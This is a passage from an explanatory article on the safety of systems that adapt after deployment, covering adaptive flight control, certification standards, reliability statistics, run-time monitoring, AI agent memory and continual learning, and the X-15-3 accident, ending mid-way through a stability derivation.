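# Safety of systems that adapt their own behaviour after deployment

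## What does it mean for a system to adapt after it is deployed?

An adaptive system is a machine or program whose operation changes the rule it will later follow. Examples include flight controllers that retune themselves after damage and AI agents that write notes about finished jobs and consult them before the next one. A fixed system keeps the rule it had when its maker released it or a regulator approved it. Engineers have far more practice in showing that fixed systems are safe, because the system they test is the same one that goes into service.

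A fixed system can still behave differently from one minute to the next. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on and off all day under the same rule. In current AI, the most familiar fixed component is the frozen model. Its developer trains it before release, and its weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its output) do not change in use.

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, distinguishes adapting from reacting by whether a system uses feedback on its performance to adjust itself. Many aircraft controllers look up their gains, the numbers that set how strongly they respond to an error, in a table indexed by speed. Such a controller is fixed, even though the aircraft handles differently at different speeds, because engineers worked out every entry beforehand. An adaptive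 controller measures how the aircraft responded and uses that measurement to refine its gains.

Wilkinson and colleagues also call systems adaptive if they adapt only while engineers are designing them. Their example is a neural network for measuring fuel, which its designers trained and then froze. Such a network is a fixed system in service, and they ask its developer to show that the means of updating it is disabled, so that it cannot become adaptive by accident.

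Adaptation is distinct from randomness. A fixed chatbot can give different answers to the same question because its software picks words partly by chance. An adaptive controller may contain no random step. Its behaviour is then predictable in principle, but Wilkinson and colleagues point out that predicting it requires knowing the controller's learning history.

### The adaptation loop

Adaptation runs in a loop, which Wilkinson and colleagues divide into collecting, analysing, deciding and acting. Observe, estimate, update and act are plainer names for much the same steps. A driver-assistance system that adjusts its following distance to its driver shows how they fit together. (All figures in this example are invented for illustration.)

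Ordinary adaptive cruise control is, despite its name, a fixed system. It holds a set time gap T to the car ahead, so that the distance it aims for is T multiplied by the car's speed. With T at 1.8 seconds and a speed of 30 metres per second, that is 54 metres. Suppose now that the manufacturer lets T change:

1. Observe. Whenever the driver is steering and braking unaided behind another car, the system records the time gap.
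2. Estimate. From a week of records it computes the gap P that the driver seems to prefer. It has to discard misleading moments, such as the seconds after another car has cut in. Here P comes out at 1.4 seconds.
3. Update. It moves its own setting part of the way towards P, by the formula T_new = T_old + k × (P − T_old). With k at 0.1, T falls from 1.8 to 1.76 seconds.
4. Act. The next time the driver switches the system on, the car follows at 52.8 metres instead of 54, and the recording starts again.

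The formula in step 3 is the update rule, the procedure that turns observations into changes. Each change is an update. If the driver's habits stay the same, ten updates bring T to about 1.54 seconds and the distance to about 46 metres. Each update changes the rule the car uses to follow traffic but leaves the update rule itself unchanged.

A larger k makes the system adapt faster. At 0.9, a single update would cut T to 1.44 seconds, so one hurried week would reset the car almost completely. At 0.1, an unusual week has little effect, but the system takes months to suit its driver. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the same trade-off in flight control, where fast adaptation can cause rough transitions and poor stability, and slow adaptation may come too late to help. They also warn that the loop can fit noise in the measurements.

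The driver in this example is the operator, the person who uses, supervises or takes over from a system. One operator habitually keeps a gap of 1.4 seconds and another 2.2. A single operator also varies from hour to hour with operator state, which means their current workload, fatigue, attention and similar conditions. A loop that averages over a week will detect the habit but not the state. To detect that a driver is exhausted tonight, a system would have to estimate the driver's state within minutes, from far less data.

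Suppose a driver tailgates at 0.6 seconds, and the manufacturer has ruled that the car must never aim for less than 1.0. This minimum is a specified limit, which is a boundary on the states, outputs or actions within which a system must stay. Starting from 1.8 seconds, the loop breaks the limit on its eleventh update, although every update followed the rule exactly. Setting a minimum value for T would prevent this breach, but it would not guarantee the real distance on the road, which also depends on the brakes and the car in front.

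Manufacturers and regulators combine these considerations in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument for the fixed car covers one value of T, while the argument for the adaptive car has to cover every value the loop could reach and how the car changes from one value to another.

### What changes, what sets it off, and how often

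The part of a system that changes differs between fields, and in adaptive control it is the controller's gains. One common design, model reference adaptive control, compares the system's actual response with a built-in model of the response the designers want, and adjusts the gains to reduce the difference. Adaptive control dates back to at least the 1960s. Wilkinson and colleagues list a research version of the F-111 military aircraft and Boeing's JDAM guided bomb among its uses, and said in 2016 that no commercial aircraft had flown with adaptive controllers.

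Machine learning systems usually adapt by changing their weights. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, may also change their stored memories, tools or workflow. An agent is called self-evolving if its experience alters any of these or its weights. Adaptive automation automatically changes the division of work between person and machine during a task. For example, a cockpit system might take over radio tuning when the pilot is overloaded.

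Updates also differ in what triggers them. Some systems update continuously, while others wait for an event. The flight controller that Wilkinson and colleagues used as their test case falls in between. It calculates new parameters from the aircraft's response but applies them only on a signal, such as a pilot's command or the detection of a failure. For commercial machine learning, *Continuous Training in Machine Learning*, a guide from the data-platform vendor Snowflake, lists four usual triggers for retraining: a scheduled date, a shift in the incoming data, enough new data, and a drop in measured performance.

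Systems adapt at rates ranging from many times a second, in a flight controller, to a few releases a year. Online learning, which updates a model or controller during operation using the data it encounters, is towards the fast end. What Snowflake calls continuous training is slower and, despite its name, intermittent. The pipeline may sit idle for a week, start on Monday night and produce a candidate model some hours later. The candidate has to pass an evaluation before it replaces the model in service.

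Whether a retraining pipeline counts as an adaptive system depends partly on who approves the new version. If data from use trigger the retraining and an automatic test selects the version to deploy, the system's operation changes its later behaviour, though slowly. If engineers examine and release each version, the result looks more like a succession of fixed systems. The practical difference for safety is whether anyone can test a version before it acts on the world. There is time to do this when updates are slow and versioned, but almost none when a controller retunes itself in mid-manoeuvre.

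### Why designers want adaptation

Engineers designing a fixed system do not know exactly which conditions it will meet, so they have to compromise on cautious settings that work tolerably across the whole range but are almost never ideal. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a system that adapts in operation can tolerate change and still perform well in current conditions.

Damage is the most dramatic reason for a system to adapt. If an aircraft loses part of a control surface, its fixed controller is suddenly relying on a wrong model of the aircraft, and Wilkinson and colleagues think adaptive control may then be the only way to keep it stable. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), a study for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues likewise expected adaptive control to make aircraft safer in adverse conditions. They also noted that certification assumes engineers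 have completely specified and verified correct behaviour before operation. This makes adaptive control especially hard to approve, even though it might save the aircraft. Wear is a milder problem, since it makes the original model of a machine inaccurate over years instead of seconds.

In machine learning, systems are more often adapted because the world changes around them. Snowflake, which sells tools for such work, cites a study of 128 pairings of models with data sets, in which performance declined over time in 91% of the pairs. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examined five years of maintenance data from the German engineering firm Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. A model that predicts failures there has to learn each new configuration without losing accuracy on the old ones still in production, and the volume of sensor data often makes it impractical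 to keep everything and retrain from scratch. Methods designed to retain old knowledge cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. Those alternatives included online learning and fine-tuning (further training on new data), which also update the model, so the result is stronger evidence about how to update a model than about whether to update it.

The remaining reason to adapt is that users differ, as the following-distance example showed. However, Wilkinson and colleagues say that adaptive control may add nothing when engineers know a system's behaviour well across its whole range, and that it can be less robust than a fixed design if it refines its parameters too slowly.

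### Where deployed AI stands in late 2026

Most deployed language models have frozen weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from January 2026, explained that telling a model it did well in a chat does not change its weights, and that what looks like memory is text in a separate database the model can consult. The main obstacle to updating the weights after deployment is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites what the weights held before. Developers therefore give the model longer inputs, let it search external documents, or attach small trainable layers to it while leaving the original weights unchanged.

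The most consequential of these workarounds is memory that an agent writes for itself. Anthropic's announcement *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes agents that carry what they learned from one session to the next. Every change to the memory is logged, and earlier versions can be restored. Anthropic reports that agents at the Japanese firm Rakuten made 97% fewer first-pass errors with this memory, though this is a customer's result published by the vendor. In May, Anthropic added "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises the memory. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) explains that developers can approve the changes first or let them take effect automatically. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process can read up to 100 sessions and builds a new memory while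 leaving the old one intact.

An agent of this kind is an adaptive system even though its model is frozen, because its behaviour depends on what it has previously written to memory. Checking only whether the weights are frozen misses this, and tests of the model alone do not cover the memory the agent has accumulated.

Laboratories are also pursuing continual learning, in which a model's weights are updated to learn new things one after another without losing the old. Google's work is the most visible. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) proposed treating a model as a set of nested learning problems to reduce forgetting. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) went further, and Google Research (2026) presented the method on its blog on 27 October. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody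 Will Announce It*, the model gathers information in short-term components while in use, then goes offline and moves it into new long-term parameters so that new facts do not overwrite old ones. It then trains on examples it has generated itself. The researchers also call this stage dreaming, but unlike Anthropic's process, it changes the weights. In a test where the model learned a sequence of unfamiliar languages, it lost almost nothing of the earlier ones. People still define the training rules, and the article discusses the design as something Google might release, not something it has released.

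A stranger result followed in November, according to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and let it edit them directly, with no training. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. That edit came from a set of eight sessions, but the model withdrew its edit in five of them. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Nobody had replicated the work when the article appeared, and the researchers want a person to approve each self-edited model.

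Commercial use of adaptive systems is most advanced where retraining is periodic and narrow. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory takes openly available models, collects feedback from its customers' working applications and automatically retrains the models on it. Harvey and Rogo use the platform for contract analysis and business valuation. Trajectory's founders say that a human stays in control of the training.

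People in the field disagree about how soon a general-purpose model will learn on the job by updating its weights. Transformer collected their positions at the start of the year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had called the lack of continual learning a huge problem in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that it was a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought the problem might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubted that a solution was needed, because he thought larger systems with enough context would do something indistinguishable from human learning.

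Later statements have not settled the matter. In September, on the podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that if AI progress stalled by 2036, which he thought unlikely, part of his default explanation would be that continual learning remained unsolved. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), is much more confident, and in Sequoia Capital's autumn interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with methods he has helped develop. He has a stake in being right, because he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

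Douglas's forecast looks doubtful on the evidence published by late November. The Google results are promising, but they come from research tests, and the self-editing model is a curiosity so far. However, laboratories do not publish everything they have working, so the published evidence is weak grounds for assuming a long wait. The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people think, and that its arrival would undercut technical alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) that assumes frozen weights.

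## Why does safety evidence about a fixed system not carry over to one that changes?

Safety findings describe a system as it was when engineers examined it. An adaptive system differs from that version after its first update, so someone has to argue separately that the findings still apply.

### How engineers assure a fixed system

Aviation has one of the most detailed methods. In the United States, developers normally satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that airborne software is fit to fly by following DO-178B, guidelines that the industry body RTCA issued in 1992, or their successor, DO-178C. The work goes roughly as follows:

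1. Safety engineers study how the aircraft's systems could fail and derive requirements for each system.
2. Developers break those requirements down into high-level software requirements, then low-level ones, then source code, and finally the executable code that runs on the flight computer.
3. Reviewers check at each level that the more detailed version meets the one above it and adds no function that nobody asked for.
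4. Testers run the executable code with normal and abnormal inputs and compare each output with the one the requirements call for.
5. They measure which parts of the code the tests have exercised. For the most critical software, they must show that every condition in every decision can change the outcome on its own.
6. Configuration managers record exactly which version passed. If anyone proposes a change, engineers first analyse how it affects the original safety assessment.

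Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, explains that safety analysts examine an informal description of the system, and the software must then match that description exactly so that it introduces no new hazards. In his view, DO-178B therefore concerns correctness directly and safety only indirectly. The safety argument holds if the analysts were right about the description, the code matches it, and the code in service is the code that reviewers and testers saw. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, notes that certifiers traditionally need the software and all its supporting documents in their final form.

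Software that has learned can pass through this process if it no longer learns. The engineers who trained and froze the fuel-measuring network described earlier could not test every possible sensor reading, so they showed mathematically that the network's output stayed bounded and well behaved between the test points. One analysis was enough because the network had only one set of weights.

### Which objectives adaptation undermines

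Wilkinson and colleagues reviewed the DO-178B/C objectives for their test-case flight controller. They found that some were probably no harder to meet than for a fixed controller, such as following coding standards and keeping separate software components from interfering with each other. Earlier, in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) grouped the DO-178B guidelines under 25 headings and marked six as harder for adaptive systems. Those six cover the software and performance requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the development records and the overall certification plan.

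The difficulty starts with the requirements. For a fixed controller, these include stability margins, the amounts of extra gain or delay the control loop can take before it becomes unstable. Jacklin points out that these margins lose their meaning when the gains keep changing. Developers must instead specify what counts as learning correctly and quickly enough, and he found no agreed measures for either.

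It is also harder to break the requirements down into requirements for separate pieces of software. A property such as "the learning settles on a stable answer" belongs to the whole loop of software and aircraft, and Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that reviewers can read the code and confirm that the separate pieces preserve it. The code's behaviour also depends on the controller's history.

Adaptation weakens test evidence the most. Learned parameters are usually real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many values. Wilkinson and colleagues consider it infeasible to show by review, test or conventional analysis that the system meets its requirements for every value. Simulation only samples the range, and the number of runs rises steeply with the number of parameters. Jacklin's example has three parameters with five test values each, which takes 5³, or 125, runs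 (the paper misprints this as 243, which is 3⁵). Ten such parameters would take almost ten million runs, which would still test only five values of each parameter.

A fixed controller can also have an infinite range of inputs, since they are often real numbers, but testers can divide those inputs into equivalence classes, ranges within which the software should behave alike, and test examples from each. Wilkinson and colleagues knew of no comparable way to divide up learned states, and they list it among the techniques that researchers still have to invent.

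A tester also needs to know what output to expect, but cannot work this out if the controller's parameters have changed through learning and nobody can observe them directly. If the controller has no random step, a developer can avoid some of this problem by logging every learned value.

Code coverage also becomes less informative, because tests can exercise every line of a learning algorithm in a few minutes while covering only a tiny part of what it could learn. Wilkinson and colleagues knew of no measure for how much of the learned state space a set of tests has covered. Configuration records that identify only the code also miss what the system has learned, because an adaptive controller's code can stay identical while its learned values and behaviour change. Jacklin's judgement that configuration management is no harder for adaptive systems is fair if it refers only to the paperwork.

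Redundancy is also less effective at detecting faults in adaptive systems. Critical aircraft systems often include two computers that calculate the same answer by different methods, so that a disagreement indicates a fault. Jacklin observes that two adaptive controllers could reach the same end state by different routes, so a disagreement along the way would not show that either was faulty.

Some airborne software developers have argued that ordinary methods can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin agrees that a developer could produce all the required documents, but objects that the guidelines contain no measure of whether the plans and tests in them are adequate. The FAA and its designated engineers judge adequacy case by case, and in 2008 they had no certified adaptive controller to compare a new one with.

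The two studies differ over how many objectives become harder to meet when a system adapts. For example, Wilkinson and colleagues thought it became harder to trace requirements through to code, but Jacklin did not. Wilkinson and colleagues' longer list seems more reliable, because they examined individual objectives while Jacklin grouped them under broad headings. However, their analysis was incomplete, and they deliberately chose a controller that is easy to model. Systems that learn in a less orderly way would probably do worse.

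### What failure-free hours can prove

A long period of operation without failure is evidence that a system is fairly reliable. Statistics can be used to estimate how reliable it is, and how much of that evidence no longer applies after an update.

If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this probability is only 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A run of 3,000 hours without failure therefore supports an upper bound of about 0.001 failures per hour, provided that the test conditions resemble those in service and somebody would have noticed a failure.

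This is weak evidence by aviation standards. Jacklin notes that certifiers often want failure rates below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system with no backup. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Nobody can test for that long, which is why certification of fixed software relies so heavily on controlling how developers write and check one exact version.

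Now suppose that the system changes every 100 hours. (The figures in this example are invented.) After 3,000 hours without a failure, 30 versions have each run for 100 hours. Taken alone, each version's record supports only an upper limit of 3/100, or 0.03 failures per hour, which is 30 times higher than the limit for a fixed system that ran for all 3,000 hours.

To claim more for the current version, an assessor has to add an assumption. If all 30 versions had the same failure rate, the assessor could pool their hours, and the bound would return to 0.001. It would also be enough to assume that no update ever raised the failure rate, because the current version would then be at least as good as all its predecessors, and the bound of 0.001 would apply to it. Without either assumption, the 3,000 hours limit only the average rate across the 30 versions. An average of 0.001 is compatible with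 29 versions that never fail, followed by a current version that fails at 0.03 per hour.

The hours are also some evidence about the update rule, which has produced a run of versions without a failure. An assessor who applies this evidence to the 31st version must assume that the next update will resemble the earlier ones. That is plausible when conditions are steady, but less so after damage or a change of user, when a system often adapts most.

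Assessors are rarely certain that an update did no harm, but conservative Bayesian inference lets them calculate with partial confidence. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires an assessor to choose a probability distribution over all possible failure rates before seeing the data, and few people can justify a particular choice. The conservative version starts from one or two statements that the assessor can defend, and calculates the result for the least favourable distribution that fits them.

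Suppose an assessor is 95% confident, after 3,000 failure-free hours, that the original version fails at no more than 0.001 per hour, and 99% sure of each later update that it did not raise the rate. In the worst case, the 5% doubt about the original and the 1% doubt about each update add up. The guaranteed confidence that the current version meets the original bound then falls to 94% after one update, 65% after thirty and zero after 95. To keep it at 90% after thirty updates, the assessor would have to be more than 99.8% sure of each one.

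Running for 100 hours without a failure after each update adds only a little confidence, because a version that failed at twice the claimed rate would still have about an 82% chance of getting through those 100 hours. The assurance has to come mainly from testing the updates themselves, when they are infrequent enough to allow it. A later section covers this testing.

### Proving the limits for every version at once

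One way round the problem is to prove that the system stays within its limits whatever it learns. Rushby suggests this in his 2009 slides for controllers that adapt continuously. Learning would then affect only how well the system performs, and the safety argument would not depend on the values it had learned.

The minimum time gap in the following-distance example allows a simple proof of this kind. The proof holds for every gap the system could learn, including untested ones, and does not depend on a record of failure-free driving hours. However, it covers only the distance the car aims for.

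Proofs for flight controllers are much harder because limiting each parameter does not alone make the aircraft stable. Engineers commonly look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is positive whenever the system is away from its target state and never increases as the system moves. It is similar to the energy of a marble in a bowl, where the marble cannot climb out if it never gains energy. Finding such a function for the controller and the aircraft together proves stability without simulating every case.

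Jacklin found several weaknesses in using a stability proof as evidence for certification. The proof needs a mathematical model of the aircraft in every flight condition of interest. If damage makes that model inaccurate, the proof no longer shows anything about stability, although damage is one of the main reasons for wanting an adaptive controller. The proof also shows that the system will settle eventually but not how soon, and an aircraft may crash before its controller has finished learning. Jacklin adds that few engineers can follow these proofs easily, so the proofs may not persuade the officials who have to approve the aircraft. This seems the least serious of his objections, because an authority can hire specialists who understand the proofs, but even they couldn't supply an accurate model of unknown damage.

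The proof must also hold once the system is implemented in software. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that developers write the required properties in mathematical form and use automated tools to check that the code preserves them. They acknowledge that the tools of the time could not fully show that the code running on the flight computer met its requirements or would always finish its calculations in time.

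Formally verifying a large neural network may be infeasible even before it changes. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report that formal verification scales poorly when applied directly to the large general-purpose models used in vehicles and robots, and that correct behaviour is hard to specify. They suggest focusing proofs on smaller components and interfaces around the model. This approach limits what the model can make the machine do, but does not establish whether the model's judgements are right.

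### Moving part of the assurance to run time

If engineers cannot examine every version of a system before release, a computer can still check some things while the system is running. In 2008, Rushby proposed making these checks part of certification, which he called run-time certification. He wanted to extend assurance to conditions that designers had not anticipated, and to keep testing before release because he thought it worked well for the conditions they had anticipated.

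His starting point is the safety case, which he writes as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

A safety argument shows that a system meets a requirement if certain assumptions hold. Engineers normally argue before release that those assumptions are true. Rushby proposed that software should also monitor the assumptions and the safety requirements during operation, wherever sensors allow. In an adaptive system, the monitor can check that an attempted recovery does not breach a safety requirement, even though nobody has examined the parameters that produced it.

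Some assumptions are impossible to monitor. In 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of violent manoeuvres after the unit that measures its motion restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure assumed that at most one would be faulty. Rushby thinks direct monitoring could not have detected that this assumption was wrong, because a system cannot always tell when its own sensors are wrong.

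He suggests that a monitor could instead look for any departure from the behaviour that engineers recorded during testing. That would help with fixed software, but an adaptive system is supposed to depart from its tested behaviour. Its monitor would have to separate useful departures from dangerous ones, which is much of the original problem.

Monitors can also cause harm by intervening wrongly. In 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a major upset when their instrument displays went blank. The monitoring logic had reset the displays because it was programmed to treat a roll rate of more than 40 degrees a second as implausible, but the aircraft was actually rolling that fast.

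Rushby's slides give a formula for this risk in an aircraft that switches to an adaptive mode only in an emergency. One term, the risk from switching when there is no emergency, is at most (1 − f) × c₂ × p. f is the share of flights that need the adaptive mode, c₂ is the harm from an unnecessary switch, and p is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause one. Since 1 − f is almost 1, nearly every flight is exposed to the risk of an unnecessary switch.

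Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in ten million needs the adaptive mode, and that a wrongful switch does as much harm as an emergency in which the aircraft fails to adapt. The mode is sure to prevent more harm than it causes only if p is below about one in ten million. If a wrongful switch does a hundredth of the harm, the limit on p rises to about one in 100,000, which is still a severe demand. Rushby thinks the most likely flaw is an error in the safety case itself, which would mean the monitor perfectly checks the wrong thing. Later sections cover what the system should do once a monitor raises the alarm, including when to hand over to a fallback controller.

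Other researchers have gone further and let the system write part of its own safety case as it runs. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for this called ENTRUST. Before release, engineers verify the software that makes the adaptation decisions and prepare a partial assurance case (a safety case widened to cover other requirements). During operation, that software fills in the missing parts with evidence about each new configuration.

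One of the two trial systems was an unmanned underwater vehicle that gathers ocean data. It had to take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres travelled, and its sensors could use no more than 120 joules over that distance. When a sensor slowed down or failed, the software considered other combinations of speed and active sensors. It used a probabilistic model to calculate whether each would meet the requirements, chose the most efficient one that did, and added the calculation to the assurance case. If it found no suitable combination within two seconds, the vehicle had to stop.

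The method worked in the researchers' experiments on both the vehicle and a currency-trading system. Re-checking the configurations took under 1.5 seconds of computing time for the vehicle and under 2 seconds for the trading system, and both had a two-second deadline. The time grows exponentially with the number of sensors or services. Calinescu and colleagues consider this version of the method suitable for systems with up to hundreds of configurations, but a controller with real-valued gains has infinitely many.

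ENTRUST comes closer than run-time monitoring alone to solving the problem of outdated evidence, because it produces evidence for each configuration. That evidence depends on the accuracy of the probabilistic model, though, and the method assumes that the underlying vehicle and its requirements are correct. It also needs a safe state that the system can switch to, such as stopping to wait for instructions, which an underwater vehicle can do but an aircraft in flight cannot. Calinescu and colleagues had not tried the method in real-world service when they published it.

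Combining evidence from different stages of a system's life into one argument remains an open problem. Zheng and colleagues propose giving each learned component a written contract that states the conditions it needs and the properties its output should have. Developers would update the contract and its version number as the model, its training data and the evidence from operation change. The proposal is a research agenda, not a tested method, and it lists both combining evidence and certification across the life cycle as unsolved.

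### Does a fixed system not lose its evidence too?

Fixed systems face much the same problem, since the world changes even if the software does not. Rushby expects most failures of certified software to come from violated assumptions, and one cause he lists is "software aging", in which the software stays constant while its surroundings change. On the Boeing 777 near Perth, fixed, certified software met a situation that its designers had ruled out. A milder case is the decline in accuracy over time that researchers have found in most machine learning models.

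No safety evidence is unconditional, even for a fixed system. In Rushby's theorem, a change in the world breaks one of the assumptions but leaves the system S unchanged. Engineers can take the same software, work out which assumption failed and repeat the affected tests under the new conditions. When an adaptive system meets a changed world, S changes too, in response to conditions that nobody tested. To reproduce a failure, engineers then need the system's learned state at the time of the failure, which they will have only if the system recorded it.

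However, a fixed system may be more dangerous than an adaptive one once its assumptions fail, as when an aircraft is damaged. The two kinds of controller should be compared under the same conditions. The fixed controller has better safety evidence in the conditions engineers tested, but neither has much outside them, where the adaptive one may keep the aircraft flying. This favours designs that adapt only when the aircraft would otherwise be lost. Rushby thinks such designs might be easier to certify, as long as the switch into adaptive mode is extremely reliable.

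## How can a controller that tunes itself become unstable?

On 15 November 1967 an X-15 rocket plane broke up in a dive from the edge of space, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Of the three X-15s that NASA and the US Air Force flew, only this one, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the first and only one in aerospace to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The problems began with an electrical fault, but in the last seconds the controller was driving the tail surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move.

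### The MH-96 and its gain rule

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet, and the plane could then climb above 350,000 feet. During a flight of about 12 minutes, the air around its tail went from fairly dense to almost nothing and back, so no single gain suited the whole flight. In two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. In the third, the X-15-3, a controller called the MH-96, made by Minneapolis-Honeywell, set them automatically.

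The MH-96 contained a simple model of how quickly the aircraft should respond to the stick. It compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the model's, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. A high gain keeps the aircraft's response close to the model's in thick or thin air. But if the gain is too high, each correction overshoots and the control loop starts to oscillate.

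According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 found the right gain by raising it until a small oscillation appeared, then adjusting it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Engineers call the gain at the edge of instability the critical gain, and a steady, self-sustaining oscillation a limit cycle.

This worked well on most of the system's 65 flights. The designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data, and the controller coped with most changes to the aircraft, including a tail panel that was an inch thicker than its partner. NASA considered the X-15-3 superior to the other two for flights out of the atmosphere. But the actual gain was often some way from critical, and the 1971 report describes several reasons:

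- Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's own commands could produce signals like the oscillation. The gain then fell at times when the pilot needed it.
- At high altitude the tail surfaces had almost no effect, so no oscillation appeared and the gain climbed to its maximum. On the way down the surfaces became effective again, but slack in the mechanical linkage delayed the oscillation that should have brought the gain down.
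- The electronics could demand faster movement than the surfaces could deliver, which was about 26 degrees a second. On two earlier flights, large, slow signals saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation. The gain rose past critical and the loop became unstable.

On both of those flights the pilot briefly lost control in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all their available movement.

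### The last flight

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstructed the flight to the second. The B-52 released the aircraft at 10:30:07.

- 10:31:07. At about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment on the right wingtip began to arc. This disturbed the aircraft's electrical system until 10:33:53.
- 10:31:28. Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and the instruments. Six seconds later he switched his main attitude instrument to a second mode, which pilots used only occasionally.
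- 10:31:40. He began a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, which exceeded its specified bank angles. The nose started to drift slowly to the right.
- 10:32:28. He reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, the functions that suppress unwanted rotation. Fifteen seconds later, ground control told him he was looking "real good".
- 10:33:05. He took direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air, apparently without disengaging the MH-96 as the procedure required.
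- 10:34:01. He reported a spin. After three turns the aircraft came out of it, at 10:34:30, into an inverted dive.
- 10:34:37. The MH-96 went into a limit cycle, which drove the control surfaces to the ends of their travel at full speed.
- 10:34:54. The aircraft began to break up.

### What caused the crash?

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky looked for the cause in the controller. They simulated the aircraft and its MH-96 controller, modelling the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface from 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. The controller's gains also went into a limit cycle.

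Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller and repeated the failure. The aircraft completed its flight almost as well as an undamaged one. The new controller started from a well-designed fixed controller and adjusted several parameters instead of one gain per axis. It also calculated how much of the tracking error came from control surfaces that had reached their limits, and did not adapt to that part. The team concluded that with such a controller, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely.

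Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, give a much broader explanation that includes failures in the electrical power, the instruments and the flight controls, and an interface that affected the pilot's decisions. According to the presentation by Barshi and colleagues, nobody had required tests of the experiment's motor in high-altitude flight conditions. They also report that the main attitude instrument had two modes, and that Adams's control movements fitted the one it was not in. NASA (2015) adds that the instrument did not indicate its mode. Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft could very likely have recovered if ground control had abandoned the mission when the malfunctions became clear.

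The two explanations overlap at the end of the flight, where Barshi and colleagues also blame the limit cycle for the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They think disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented it, and they list the MH-96's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a known fault. An engineer could have predicted the oscillation with describing functions, a pencil-and-paper method for finding when a nonlinear control loop will oscillate, but Jeb Orr told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

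The broader explanation is a more convincing account of the accident. Dydek and colleagues had no flight recordings and worked from the radio transcript. Their simulated fault was permanent, whereas the real disturbance came and went, and ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. A second automatic controller stood in for the pilot, so nobody in the simulation could misread an instrument. The simulation also did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. It does show that a modern design can tolerate a fault that the MH-96 cannot. Their claim about all 200 flights goes well beyond that. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky were more cautious in a later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), where they wrote about how events "might have led" to the crash.

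### A gain that can only rise

The MH-96 had no mathematical proof of stability. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had found update rules that did. The simplest case has a single adjustable gain:

y' = ay + u

u = −ky

k' = gy²

Here y is the distance from the target, for example an error in pitch, and y' is its rate of change. The number a describes how fast the error grows if it is not corrected. The controller applies a correction u proportional to the error, with gain k. The update rule in the third line raises k whenever there is an error, at a speed set by g.

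Substituting the second line into the first gives y' = (a − k)y, so the error shrinks whenever k is larger than a. The designer does not need to know a, because if k is too small, the error grows and pushes k up until it exceeds a. The error then dies away and k stops rising.

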